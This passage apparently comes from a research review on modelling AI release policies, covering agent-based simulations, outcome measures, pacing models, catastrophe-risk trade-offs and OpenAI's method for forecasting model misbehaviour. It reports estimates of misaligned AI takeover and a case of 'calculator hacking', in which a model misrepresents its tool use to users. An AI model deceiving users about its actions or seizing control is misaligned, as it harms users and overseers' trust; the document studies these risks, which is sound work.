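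Fofanah's firms follow written rules, whereas in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) a language model makes the firms' decisions. The simulation covers 300 firms in 11 industries for 300 days. Every three days, the program gives Qwen3-8B, a small language model, a description of a firm's cash, attitude to risk and recent losses, and of what similar firms are doing. The model decides whether the firm adopts, renews or drops an AI service, and bargains with the four AI vendors. In half of the runs, firms can buy insurance against losses from AI errors.

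The errors come from real attempts at office work. An AI agent carried out more than 68,000 tasks, such as tidying folders and updating records, in isolated workspaces. A program checked the results and converted mistakes into financial losses. Firms with and without insurance face the same underlying errors.

Yuan and colleagues also replaced the language model with written rules and ran the version with insurance again:

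| | Language model, no insurance | Language model, insurance | Written rules, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 75.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% |
| Firms with insurance at the end | 0% | 82.1% | 41.4% |
| Bankruptcies | 4.3 | 1.3 | 4.7 |

On average over three runs, more firms use AI and fewer go bankrupt with insurance. The gap in adoption peaks at an average of 28.5 percentage points and shrinks to 9.4 by the end of the run, so insurance mostly makes firms adopt AI earlier. It could therefore offset part of the delay from a staged release.

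However, replacing the language model with written rules changes adoption and bankruptcies about as much as removing insurance does. Yuan and colleagues report no runs that combine written rules with no insurance, so it isn't clear whether insurance would help rule-based firms.

The language model also has less influence on firms' decisions than the description suggests. It scores each decision, and a firm adopts AI only if the score exceeds a threshold calculated by the program. The threshold falls as more of the firm's neighbours adopt AI. Without an insurance market, the program counts only 80 percent of the neighbours' adoption. With an insurance market, it counts 83 percent at first and nearly all of their adoption once they are insured. Part of the effect of insurance on adoption is therefore written into the code.

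Some of the checks have a similar weakness. One test rejects the hypothesis that firms consider all four vendors, but the program never shows them more than three. A more informative result is that simulated large firms and technology firms tend to lead in adopting AI, as they do in European statistics. Yuan and colleagues also varied seven assumptions in both directions, including the price of insurance and the severity of losses. Insurance raised adoption in all 14 cases, by between 3.9 and 12.6 points, but they ran each case with only one set of random numbers.

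Several assumptions in the simulation favour insurance. Insured firms are assumed to be no more careless than uninsured ones, no failure hits all of a vendor's customers at once, and insurers pay valid claims before the program checks whether a firm is bankrupt. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The assumption about vendors matters most for AI policy, since a fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of firms on the same day. The early stages of a release would limit the number of firms affected.

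### Do the simulated people behave like people?

Language-model agents can explain their decisions fluently, which is easily mistaken for realism. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations with such agents and found that many were judged only on whether the behaviour was believable. Even the most rigorous checks didn't establish that the results were accurate enough for the simulation's purpose. The title of the review's 2026 journal version calls validation "the central challenge" for such simulations.

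Older agent-based models had this problem too, because different rules for individuals can produce the same overall pattern. For example, adoption in Yuan and colleagues' model follows an S-shaped curve, as it has for many real technologies. This match is weak evidence that their simulated firms behave like real ones, since many other assumptions would produce the same curve.

Larooij and Törnberg think language models make simulations harder to validate, partly because the models' choices are hard to trace and the same question may get a different answer when asked again. Language models also tend to portray members of social groups as stereotypes, and may refer to events that never happened in the simulation.

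In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) tested how differently from people AI agents can behave. They put 100 agents in a simulated tourist district in Nepal, where the agents worked, ran businesses and set prices. Arrivals rose twelvefold from the run with the fewest tourists to the run with the most, and business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages hardly changed and owners repriced only about 0.3 percent of menu items. The researchers also gave 20 agents 5,000 rupees each, and almost two weeks later the agents had spent only 3 to 4 percent of the money. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall, although these estimates often cover several months.

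The money in this simulation added up at every hour of all 91 runs, but the households were slow to spend more when their income rose. A simulation can therefore pass every internal check while its households behave nothing like real ones. If a government used such agents to test a basic income, the payments would seem to barely raise demand. If the agents were just as slow to cut their spending after losing a job, mass layoffs would look harmless.

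The length of a run can also change the conclusion. After two simulated weeks, 21 percent of the agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution. In the one run that lasted 26 weeks, 46 percent had. Simulating a pause of several months therefore requires a run that lasts longer than the pause.

The best reply to the critics is to compare simulated behaviour with records. According to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), the platform AgentSociety does this with established surveys of people's attitudes. *Economic World Model* (2026) compares simulated paths of the economy with observed ones and uses the differences to adjust the model. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated households to estimate consumer confidence, and simulated firms to estimate an index based on surveys of purchasing managers. Both estimates are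 for months that fall after the end of the language model's training data.

This is a much better test than asking whether the agents are believable, because the estimates can turn out to be wrong. But a modeller can learn little from consumer confidence in an ordinary month about how households would respond to an AI system that replaces a tenth of the work in their industry. To compare policies, the modeller would want evidence that the agents respond correctly to a change, such as a lost job or a sudden rise in prices.

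### Reducing the risks of language-model agents

Simulated people are often too similar to one another. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most of the studies that measured variation found less of it than in human populations. Suppose that each firm adopts AI when the expected saving exceeds some minimum, and that this minimum averages 10 percent across firms. A new system then raises the expected saving from 8 to 10 percent. If the minimum varies among firms with a standard deviation of 4 points, another 19 percent of firms adopt AI. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, another 48 percent do. Agents that are too similar would therefore turn a gradual change into a sudden one and make a slow release look more valuable than it is. Setting each firm's minimum from survey data, instead of letting the language model choose it, would avoid this.

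The wording of the instructions can also affect the results. A language model told to protect a company from costly AI errors may adopt AI later than one told not to fall behind competitors, though a real manager has both concerns. The modeller should run every policy with several reasonable wordings and with more than one language model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced one language model with another, every outcome they measured changed, but removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect on any outcome. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such checks.

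Training data can also contain the outcome being simulated. A language model used to simulate firms and researchers after the release of GPT-2 in 2019 was probably trained on accounts of what happened next, so it may reproduce that history without simulating anything. Changing the names and dates might not prevent this. Using events from after the training data ends, as Zhang and colleagues do, is safer, but few AI releases are recent enough to test this way.

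Language models are easier to check when they make only some of the decisions. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), the language model chooses from a short list of actions for each worker, such as learning new skills or looking for another job, and written rules then update jobs and wages. The agents in *AgentEconomist* (2026) also combine a language model's reasoning with data, in an economy of households, firms, a government and a bank. This design lets a modeller replace the language model with a written rule for one kind of agent at a time. If replacing it for households changes whether immediate or staged release looks better, the modeller needs better evidence on how households spend before recommending either.

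## Choosing outcome measures

The same runs can favour different rules depending on which outcome the modeller measures. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares six rules for one laboratory. The ceiling on hazard is best when rules are judged by their worst month, because it never lets the hazard exceed 0.0492 a month. Gan's equations imply a final hazard of about 0.077 under the compute floors. But the probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff period is 16 percent under the compute floors and 64.5 percent under the ceiling. Someone who mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival would instead choose the safety floor, which uses none of the laboratory's lead.

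### Seven measures

| Measure | Unit | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | Percent | Until every policy reaches the same capability | When the danger comes; danger that remains afterwards; smaller disasters |
| Peak monthly hazard | Rate per month | The worst month | How many other months come close to the peak |
| Incidents and losses | Number, rate per use, money | From release until late reports have arrived | Unreported incidents; whether a total is many small losses or one huge one |
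| Output and services | Money or an index, usually discounted | A stated number of years | Who benefits; the chance of a catastrophe |
| Employment | Percent out of work; months without work per 100 workers | Until displaced workers have had time to find jobs | Pay in the new jobs; people who stop looking |
| Lead used | Months | The longest delay at any level of capability | What the delay achieved; how the rival responds |
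| Distribution of gains and harms | Gain or loss for each group | The same as for the total | The size of the total; differences within groups |

Several outcome measures can mislead even when calculated correctly. For example, the same reduction in cumulative hazard H lowers the probability of catastrophe less when H starts higher. Lowering H by 1 cuts the probability from 63 percent to zero if H was 1, but only from 98 to 95 percent if H was 4. Reporting H as well keeps readers from dismissing a policy that removes a lot of hazard from a very dangerous path.

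One release plan can cause fewer incidents than another but have a higher incident rate. Suppose a staged release produces 10 incidents in 100,000 uses, and an immediate release produces 50 in a million. The staged release has fewer incidents, but each use is twice as likely to cause one. Financial losses are easy to count twice. If a firm loses 1 million to an AI error and its insurer pays 800,000 of that, the total loss is still 1 million, not 1.8 million.

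A slower release can lower peak unemployment without lowering the total. Some models also combine several measures into one. In the defender-first model, for example, defender welfare includes both the damage from attacks and a penalty for each action, so the modeller should report the damage separately.

The modeller also has to decide how to treat runs that end in catastrophe. If average unemployment is calculated only from runs in which people survive, a reckless policy may look good for workers because its worst runs are left out.

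### What customers lose

Gan's measure of customer services shows how much depends on the period. Over q months, the value of the services is

J = ∫ e^(−rt) · √(10^F · iK) dt

with the integral running from 0 to q. As before, K is compute, i is the share that serves customers, and F is capability. The factor 10^F makes service quality rise tenfold over the takeoff period. Because of the square root, four times as much compute is worth only twice as much to customers, so they benefit from steady service. The discount rate r is 3 percent a year. A policy's service loss is the percentage by which its J falls short of the full-speed value.

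Compute doubles every six months in this calculation, so services in the last month of the five years are worth about 100 times as much as those in the first month, before discounting. The first two years contribute only 7 percent of the five-year total, so a laboratory could give customers nothing for two years and lose only that share if it then returned to the full-speed level of service.

The next table applies the measure to three versions of learn-then-replay, in which the laboratory does only safety research for some months and then repeats the full-speed path:

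| Version | Months of safety research only | Loss over two years | Loss over five years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare compute goes to safety | 12 | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| Cheapest version that keeps the hazard ceiling | 7.5 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Safety research returns to its usual 5 percent share | 12 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |

All the probabilities hold only if the fitted safety yield is correct. During the replay in the cheapest version, 39 percent of compute goes to customers, 40 percent to safety research and 21 percent to capability research.

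Neither of the top two versions dominates, because each is better than the other on at least one measure. Putting all spare compute into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points compared with the version that gives up the fewest services, but it gives up another 8.9 percent of five-year services. That is a loss of about 1.5 percent of services for each point of risk removed, or 8 percent when measured over two years. Putting all spare compute into safety also leaves room for error, while the other version exceeds the ceiling if the yield is even slightly lower than expected.

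The bottom version is riskier than the least disruptive one and loses customers more service over five years, so a modeller could reject it. But over two years it loses them slightly less service, so the least disruptive version is no longer better on both measures.

The loss of services also depends on the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, putting all spare compute into safety reduces five-year services by 43 percent, because customers get nothing for the first four years. The version with the smallest reduction then loses 6.1 percent.

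Gan doesn't reduce the value of services to account for the chance of a catastrophe. The percentages here assume that a catastrophe stops services, and they compare expected services with those on a full-speed path without a catastrophe. Over five years, customers can expect about 88 percent under the cheapest version, 85 percent if all spare compute goes to safety, and only about a quarter at full speed. Over six years, the cheapest version provides about 90 percent and the version that puts all spare compute into safety provides 92 percent, so the extra year changes which of the two is better for customers.

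### Growth against extinction

Weighing lost services against lives requires an exchange rate between them. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) derives one from the value people place on staying alive.

In Jones's simpler model, society uses AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g, but every year there is a hazard δ that AI kills everyone. Society chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

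Here u is the satisfaction people get from consumption, c₀ is consumption today, and death counts as zero. Using AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

v(c) ≤ g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

The quantity v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If AI raises growth (g) to 10 percent a year at a hazard (δ) of 1 percent, g/δ is 10. Society should then continue until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

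How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With today's consumption set to 1, if γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln c and reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. This takes 40 years, with a 33 percent chance of extinction in that time. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. Society then stops after 4.5 years, having taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. With a hazard of 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is only 5, and society should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones made up both hazards for illustration.

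A second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking for different benefits:

| Risk aversion, γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
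| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit. If γ is 2 or 3, people are already fairly close to that limit, so even infinite consumption is worth little more than fast growth. Longer lives don't lose their value in this way, which is why medical progress can justify a much larger risk.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from population growth, since births stay the same while deaths fall. Jones shows that the effect doesn't depend on endless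 population growth. If the number of births is fixed and lives become twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everybody's welfare would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

In Jones's model, someone with a γ of 2 who expects no medical gains would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 4.9 percent for the entire benefit of fast growth. Gan's two versions differ in catastrophe risk by 6 percentage points, so for this person, giving up some temporary services to avoid the extra risk is worthwhile.

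But the exchange rate comes from how people value their own lives. Jones points out that the model treats the certain death of 10 percent of the population the same as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risks.

The model also leaves out safety research, so waiting can't make AI safer. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best until the risk stops falling. Houlden added pauses to the model in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, but the program at first stopped at a local optimum, a policy better than similar ones but not the best overall. After the code was corrected in 2025, the results showed that pausing was worthwhile in some cases. When all outcomes are put on one scale, it's worth checking that the program has found the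 best policy on that scale.

### Years of life for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses years of life as the common scale and counts only people who already exist. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might cure ageing. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If mortality stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

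(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent depends heavily on how much people value distant years. With a yearly discount rate ρ added, Bostrom's general formula becomes

x < 1 − (q₀/q₁) · (m₁ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ)

where m₀ and m₁ are yearly mortality before and after superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life. With a discount rate of 3 percent and no change in quality, the limit falls from 97 to 44 percent. If life also becomes twice as good, it rises to 72 percent.

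These limits compare launching now with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, expected years of life keep rising with delay as long as

yearly fall in x > m₀ · (1 − x) − m₁

The left side is what a year of safety research achieves. The right side mainly reflects the people who would die in that year but could have lived much longer after a successful launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. With Bostrom's mortality rates and no discounting, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 19 percent.

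Bostrom finds that very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, unless the risk is so high that launching is never worthwhile. Discounting lengthens the wait if superintelligence only extends life, but shortens it if life would also become much better. Risk aversion also lengthens the wait. Bostrom's γ of 0.26 applies to years of life and Jones's γ of 2 applies to consumption, so the two aren't comparable. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, since old and sick people can't wait long and poor people have less to lose.

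In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Safety research should progress fastest during the pause because researchers then have the actual system to study, assuming they can study it without losing control of it.

### Who counts

Counting future people can change the answer more than any of these adjustments. If the long future outweighs everything else, the loss from a year's delay is the chance that some other disaster ends humanity during that year, rather than the 2.5 percent of value lost through ordinary deaths, which humanity survives. If this chance is 0.1 percent a year and negligible after a successful launch, the best wait in the same example grows from 9 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 1 percent.

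A laboratory's leaders may therefore prefer to launch earlier than is best for humanity, even if they expect that a failed launch would kill them too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reaches the same conclusion and warns that safety techniques could backfire if they make such leaders more willing to risk a launch.

Life expectancy is also an average, so a small chance of an enormous gain can dominate it. A launch with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone can still raise expected remaining life from 40 to 56 years. Bostrom includes risk aversion partly for this reason.

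In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper, another critic expected people to quote its calculations in support of acceleration, even though the calculations assume away most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and did not defend it as the whole truth. According to the preface to the forum version, he had planned a second analysis focused on existential risk but set it aside because of length.

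### Reporting outcomes separately

Gan reports catastrophe risk and service loss side by side instead of choosing an exchange rate between them. A decision-maker can first discard any policy that another one dominates. For the remaining policies, the modeller can calculate how much service is lost for each reduction in risk, such as the 1.5 percent of five-year services lost for each point of catastrophe risk avoided. People who disagree about the value of future lives can use the same results.

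The drawback is that somebody still has to choose, and may not explain how much of one outcome they would give up for another. Fixed limits can hide this choice. Gan tests a policy that puts half of the compute into safety research and about 8 percent into capability research. The policy lowers the probability of catastrophe under all ten sets of assumptions tried, but in the worst case customers lose 5.18 percent of services over five years. A government would reject it if the limit on losses were 5 percent, but accept it if the limit were 6 percent. Showing how the decision changes near the limit is therefore more useful than reporting only a pass or fail.

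### Averages and worst cases

Suppose one release policy causes losses of $10 million in every run, while another causes no losses in 99 runs and $1 billion in the hundredth. Both average $10 million. The second policy's median and 95th percentile losses are zero, so it looks safe unless the modeller also reports the worst run. If the $1 billion loss has a 1 percent chance of occurring in each run, there is a 37 percent chance that it won't occur in any of 100 runs. Estimating rare losses therefore requires many more runs, or a separate calculation of how likely they are.

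Averaging over uncertain assumptions can also hide cases where a policy increases risk. Gan's ten sets of assumptions vary how productive safety research is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger systems, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. With each rule adjusted to use 12 months of lead, the hazard ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points on average, and the pause that gives all compute to customers lowers it by 12. But the ceiling raises the probability in four of the ten cases, by as much as 24.5 points, while the pause lowers it in every case, by at least 6.4 points. A cautious government might therefore prefer the pause despite its smaller average reduction. The ten cases are not a random sample, so these results do not mean that the ceiling has a 40 percent chance of making things worse.

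### Choosing before seeing the results

Seven measures, each with three possible periods and three ways of summarising the runs, give 63 ways to compare two policies. Even an honest modeller who looks through all of them will probably find one that favours the policy they already liked. For example, five years and six years both sound like reasonable periods for measuring services, but they favoured different policies above.

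Before simulating the policies, the modeller should write down which outcomes to measure, over what periods, and how to treat catastrophes. It also helps to decide how large a difference has to be to matter, because with enough runs even a trivial difference will look reliable. People whom the policies would harm, such as workers or small firms without early access, should have a say at this stage, since a harm that nobody measures can't affect the comparison. If the runs reveal an important unexpected harm, the modeller should add a measure for it and state that they added it after seeing the results.

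## Setting parameters and checking them against events

The pacing model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a month of ordinary safety research adds 0.0861 to the stock of safety knowledge. The doubling time comes from records. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Sevilla and colleagues (2022), who found that the compute used to train AI models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Nobody has measured the safety research figure, though it looks just as precise. Gan worked backwards to it from an example of how much regulation might help.

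### The evidence behind each number

A parameter's value can be measured, elicited, fitted or assumed. Elicited values are estimates from experts, or from a language model playing experts. Fitted values are chosen to make the model reproduce a known or assumed result. The table sorts the most important inputs into these four groups.

| Input | Value in use | Evidence and source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
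| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Measured: Sevilla and colleagues | Covers compute for training models, not everything a laboratory owns; may not continue |
| Time for users to install a patch | 9 weeks | Measured: Edgescan | An average that the defender-first model treats as a maximum |
| Use of AI at work | 2.2% of the value of American wages | Estimated: MIT Media Lab | A level at one time, with no speed of adoption |
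| Chance of writing an exploit in a week with Mythos Preview | 26% | Elicited from GPT-5.1: Landolt and colleagues | No comparison with real attackers |
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgement: AI Futures Project | The group's own forecasts leave a 10% chance of more than 3.6 years, or even 15.5, depending on the forecast |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement: AI Futures Project | Offered as an example; others estimate 5 to 25% |
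| Time a rival needs to catch a halted leader | 12 months | Judgement: AI Futures Project | No leader has halted for that long |
| Safety yield | 0.0861 a month | Fitted: Gan | Depends on an assumed benefit of regulation |
| Share of the danger in the upper half of the capability scale | 75% | Assumed: Gan | Nobody has measured the scale |
| Compute for capability research, safety research and customers | 50, 5 and 45% | Assumed: Gan | Anthropic's paying customers account for at most 27% of its compute spending |
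| Laboratory's loss from withholding a model for a week | One twentieth of a week's damage from an unpatched flaw | Assumed: Landolt and colleagues | No public data |

Modelers can misapply even a measured number. Edgescan, a security company, reports that known flaws in the software sector take an average of 63 days to repair. Landolt and colleagues convert this to nine weeks and assume that the share of protected users rises evenly from none to all over that time. The average user in their game therefore waits only about five weeks. For the average wait to be 63 days, the rise would have to take about 17 weeks. Slower installation leaves users exposed for longer under every release policy, but finding out how it changes the best window would require solving the game again.

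### Where the safety yield comes from

The AI Futures Project calls its cap on each company's risk a safety-case regime. In its example, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and the regime reduces this to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

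The example contains no safety yield, so Gan has to derive one. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual 5 percent of compute and no growth in compute. Afterwards the laboratory follows its original path. The yield σ must then satisfy

h₀ · (1 − e^(−12σ)) / σ + 1.386 · e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The first term is the danger of keeping the initial system in use for a year, with h₀ at 0.00235 a month. The second is the cumulative hazard at full speed, reduced by the year's new knowledge. The right-hand side is the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe. The solution is 0.0861.

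Using the model to argue for a pause is circular. Gan assumes that regulation lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent and attributes the whole reduction to a year of safety research. This assumption makes safety research productive, so a year's pause comes out as very valuable. Someone who expected regulation to achieve nothing would replace the 40 percent with 75, and the same equation would give a yield of 0.0017. At that yield, a pause at the start achieves nothing.

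Gan states openly that equating the regime with a pause is a modelling assumption. The algebra holds for any yield, so the circularity doesn't affect the proofs, but it affects every percentage that relies on the fitted value. The next table solves the same equation under other assumptions:

| Assumption about the regime | Fitted yield per month | Later hazard removed by a month of research |
|---|---|---|
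| Risk falls to 40%, entirely through a year of ordinary safety research (Gan's choice) | 0.086 | 8.3% |
| Risk falls only to 60% | 0.037 | 3.6% |
| Risk falls to 40%, but the laboratory moves its capability compute to safety research for the year | 0.040 | 3.9% |
| Risk falls to 40%, but half of the reduction in cumulative hazard comes from other measures | 0.034 | 3.3% |

Under the last two assumptions, the AI Futures Project's 40 percent stays the same, but the yield still falls by more than half. If the laboratory moves its compute, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast during the year, so an ordinary month of research must contribute less for the total to stay the same.

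The last assumption may be closest to what the AI Futures Project had in mind. The project prefers safety cases partly because they reward measures other than delay, such as withdrawing a misaligned model, choosing a safer design, or paying for better monitoring. It also wants most of the slowdown to come late in the takeoff, when more capable AI systems can help with the research, whereas Gan puts the pause at the beginning.

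The difference changes what a government can promise. At a yield of 0.034, with the hazards rescaled to keep the 75 percent, even a laboratory doing only safety research would need about 34 months instead of 17.2 to meet the hazard ceiling, exceeding the 30-month limit on delay.

Changing the length of the takeoff is a much weaker test. When Gan doubles it to 36 months and refits the model, the yield only falls from 0.0861 to 0.0840, because the two assumed probabilities and the 12-month pause still determine almost all of it.

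### Lower estimates of the danger

Many people consider 75 percent far too high. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods from the 75 percent, which is the risk during one 18-month takeoff, but they show how far opinions differ.

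Gan runs the scenario again at 25, 10 and 5 percent, assuming each time that the year's pause removes the same fraction of cumulative hazard, about 63 percent. The probabilities after the pause follow from that assumption:

| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | After the 12-month pause | Reduction (points) | Matching ceiling on monthly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 | 0.0492 |
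| 25% | 10% | 15 | 0.0102 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 | 0.0037 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 | 0.0018 |

A government that would use up a year's lead to remove 35 percentage points of risk may refuse to do so to remove only 3. The minimum yield needed to meet both the ceiling and the deadline stays at 0.57 times the fitted value in every row, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the danger.

None of these runs tests the yield, because the fraction that the pause removes never changes. In reality, estimates of the yield and of the probability of catastrophe are probably related. A researcher may put the probability at 5 percent because ordinary safety research seems to be working well, which implies a high yield, or because AI seems unlikely to become powerful enough to take over, which implies nothing about the yield. A modeller who asks experts for the probability of catastrophe should therefore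 also ask them how much a year of research would change it.

### Five experts played by one language model

Landolt and colleagues estimate the weekly success rates in the defender-first model with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. The experts are five personas, all played by GPT-5.1: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. They chose GPT-5.1, which isn't one of the five AI models under assessment, so that no model would be used to assess itself.

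The personas all read the same evidence, which includes benchmark tests of finding and exploiting flaws, tests of repairing software, data on how quickly attackers turn a patch into an exploit, and developers' reports on their AI models. Each persona then gives a weekly success rate for each step, with a level of confidence and a reason. The average rate for writing an exploit with Mythos Preview is 26 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points among the personas.

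This spread shows how much the answer depends on the persona. It doesn't show how far the answer is from the truth, because all five share the same training and the same evidence. If GPT-5.1 misjudges what a benchmark score means for a real attack, all five personas will probably make the same mistake. When n experts' errors have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

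independent experts. If r is 0.9, an invented figure, the five personas are worth 1.1 experts. Landolt and colleagues draw their uncertain success rates from this spread, so their result that early access is best in 80 to 95 percent of runs doesn't allow for a shared error.

Benchmark scores are also hard to convert into weekly rates. A benchmark measures how often an AI model completes a set task within the test's limits, while the game uses the chance that an attacker succeeds in a week of real work. That chance also depends on how many times the attacker can try. If each attempt has a 26 percent chance of success and an attacker makes five independent attempts in a week, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent.

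Project Glasswing provides a rough check on the panel's estimates for the defender. The panel gives a defender with Mythos Preview a 31 percent chance per week of writing a patch and a 37 percent chance per week of testing it. At those rates, a defender who has already found a flaw and works on it every week would ship the patch within five months more than 99 percent of the time. Yet of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by May, at most 39 percent had a known patch more than five months later.

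The panel's rates could still be right for a company with enough staff, but they are badly wrong for overloaded open-source maintainers. Landolt and colleagues find that the rates for writing and testing patches affect the damage more than the other rates do.

A better elicitation would include questions whose answers the modeller can check, such as what share of the flaws reported this month will have a patch in three months. The modeller could then give more weight to experts who predicted well, and compare the language model with human maintainers and attackers who answered the same questions. The answers must become known only after the language model's training.

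### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI has a method for estimating one simulation input, how often a new model will misbehave, and checking the estimate after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that show it. After the release, the researchers grade the new model's real conversations in the same way.

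OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four AI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have a forecast rate of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method also correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. For prohibited content, it was right in 92 percent of such cases, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused problems in the past.

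A much simpler forecast is that the new AI model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation beat this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better, contrary to what Williams and colleagues had predicted. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Anyone who builds a more elaborate model should run the same comparison, because a forecast based on a bad test is easier to beat than one based on the old model's rate.

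The largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which the AI model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, particularly in how tools behave. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the environment.

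The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had already updated their method after GPT-5.4 came out, so the test was also slightly less strict than it sounds. OpenAI's summary calls the forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the update.

Several other limits matter for anyone who wants to use the results:

- OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it can't estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe.
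- The users were talking to the old AI model. They may ask a stronger one for different things, and the method simulates only one reply.
- The main study leaves out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

OpenAI tested coding agents separately, using 120,000 records of its employees' work. Giving the agents access to live systems would have been dangerous, so a language model imitated the tools. When the model had enough information about the original files and tool responses, a classifier could barely tell the imitation from the real thing.

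Outsiders such as regulators could make a rough forecast without access to private conversations. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

Deployment Simulation could supply an input to a policy model, such as the incident rate for a stage gate, but it doesn't compare social policies. If the first stage had 30,000 uses and calculator hacking counted as an incident, the forecast would be 0.5 incidents and the actual number about 11, so a gate designed around the forecast would probably close. To learn whether closing the gate does more good than harm, a modeller would have to represent the damage from each incident, the users who lose access, and the rivals who continue.

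### Testing the whole model

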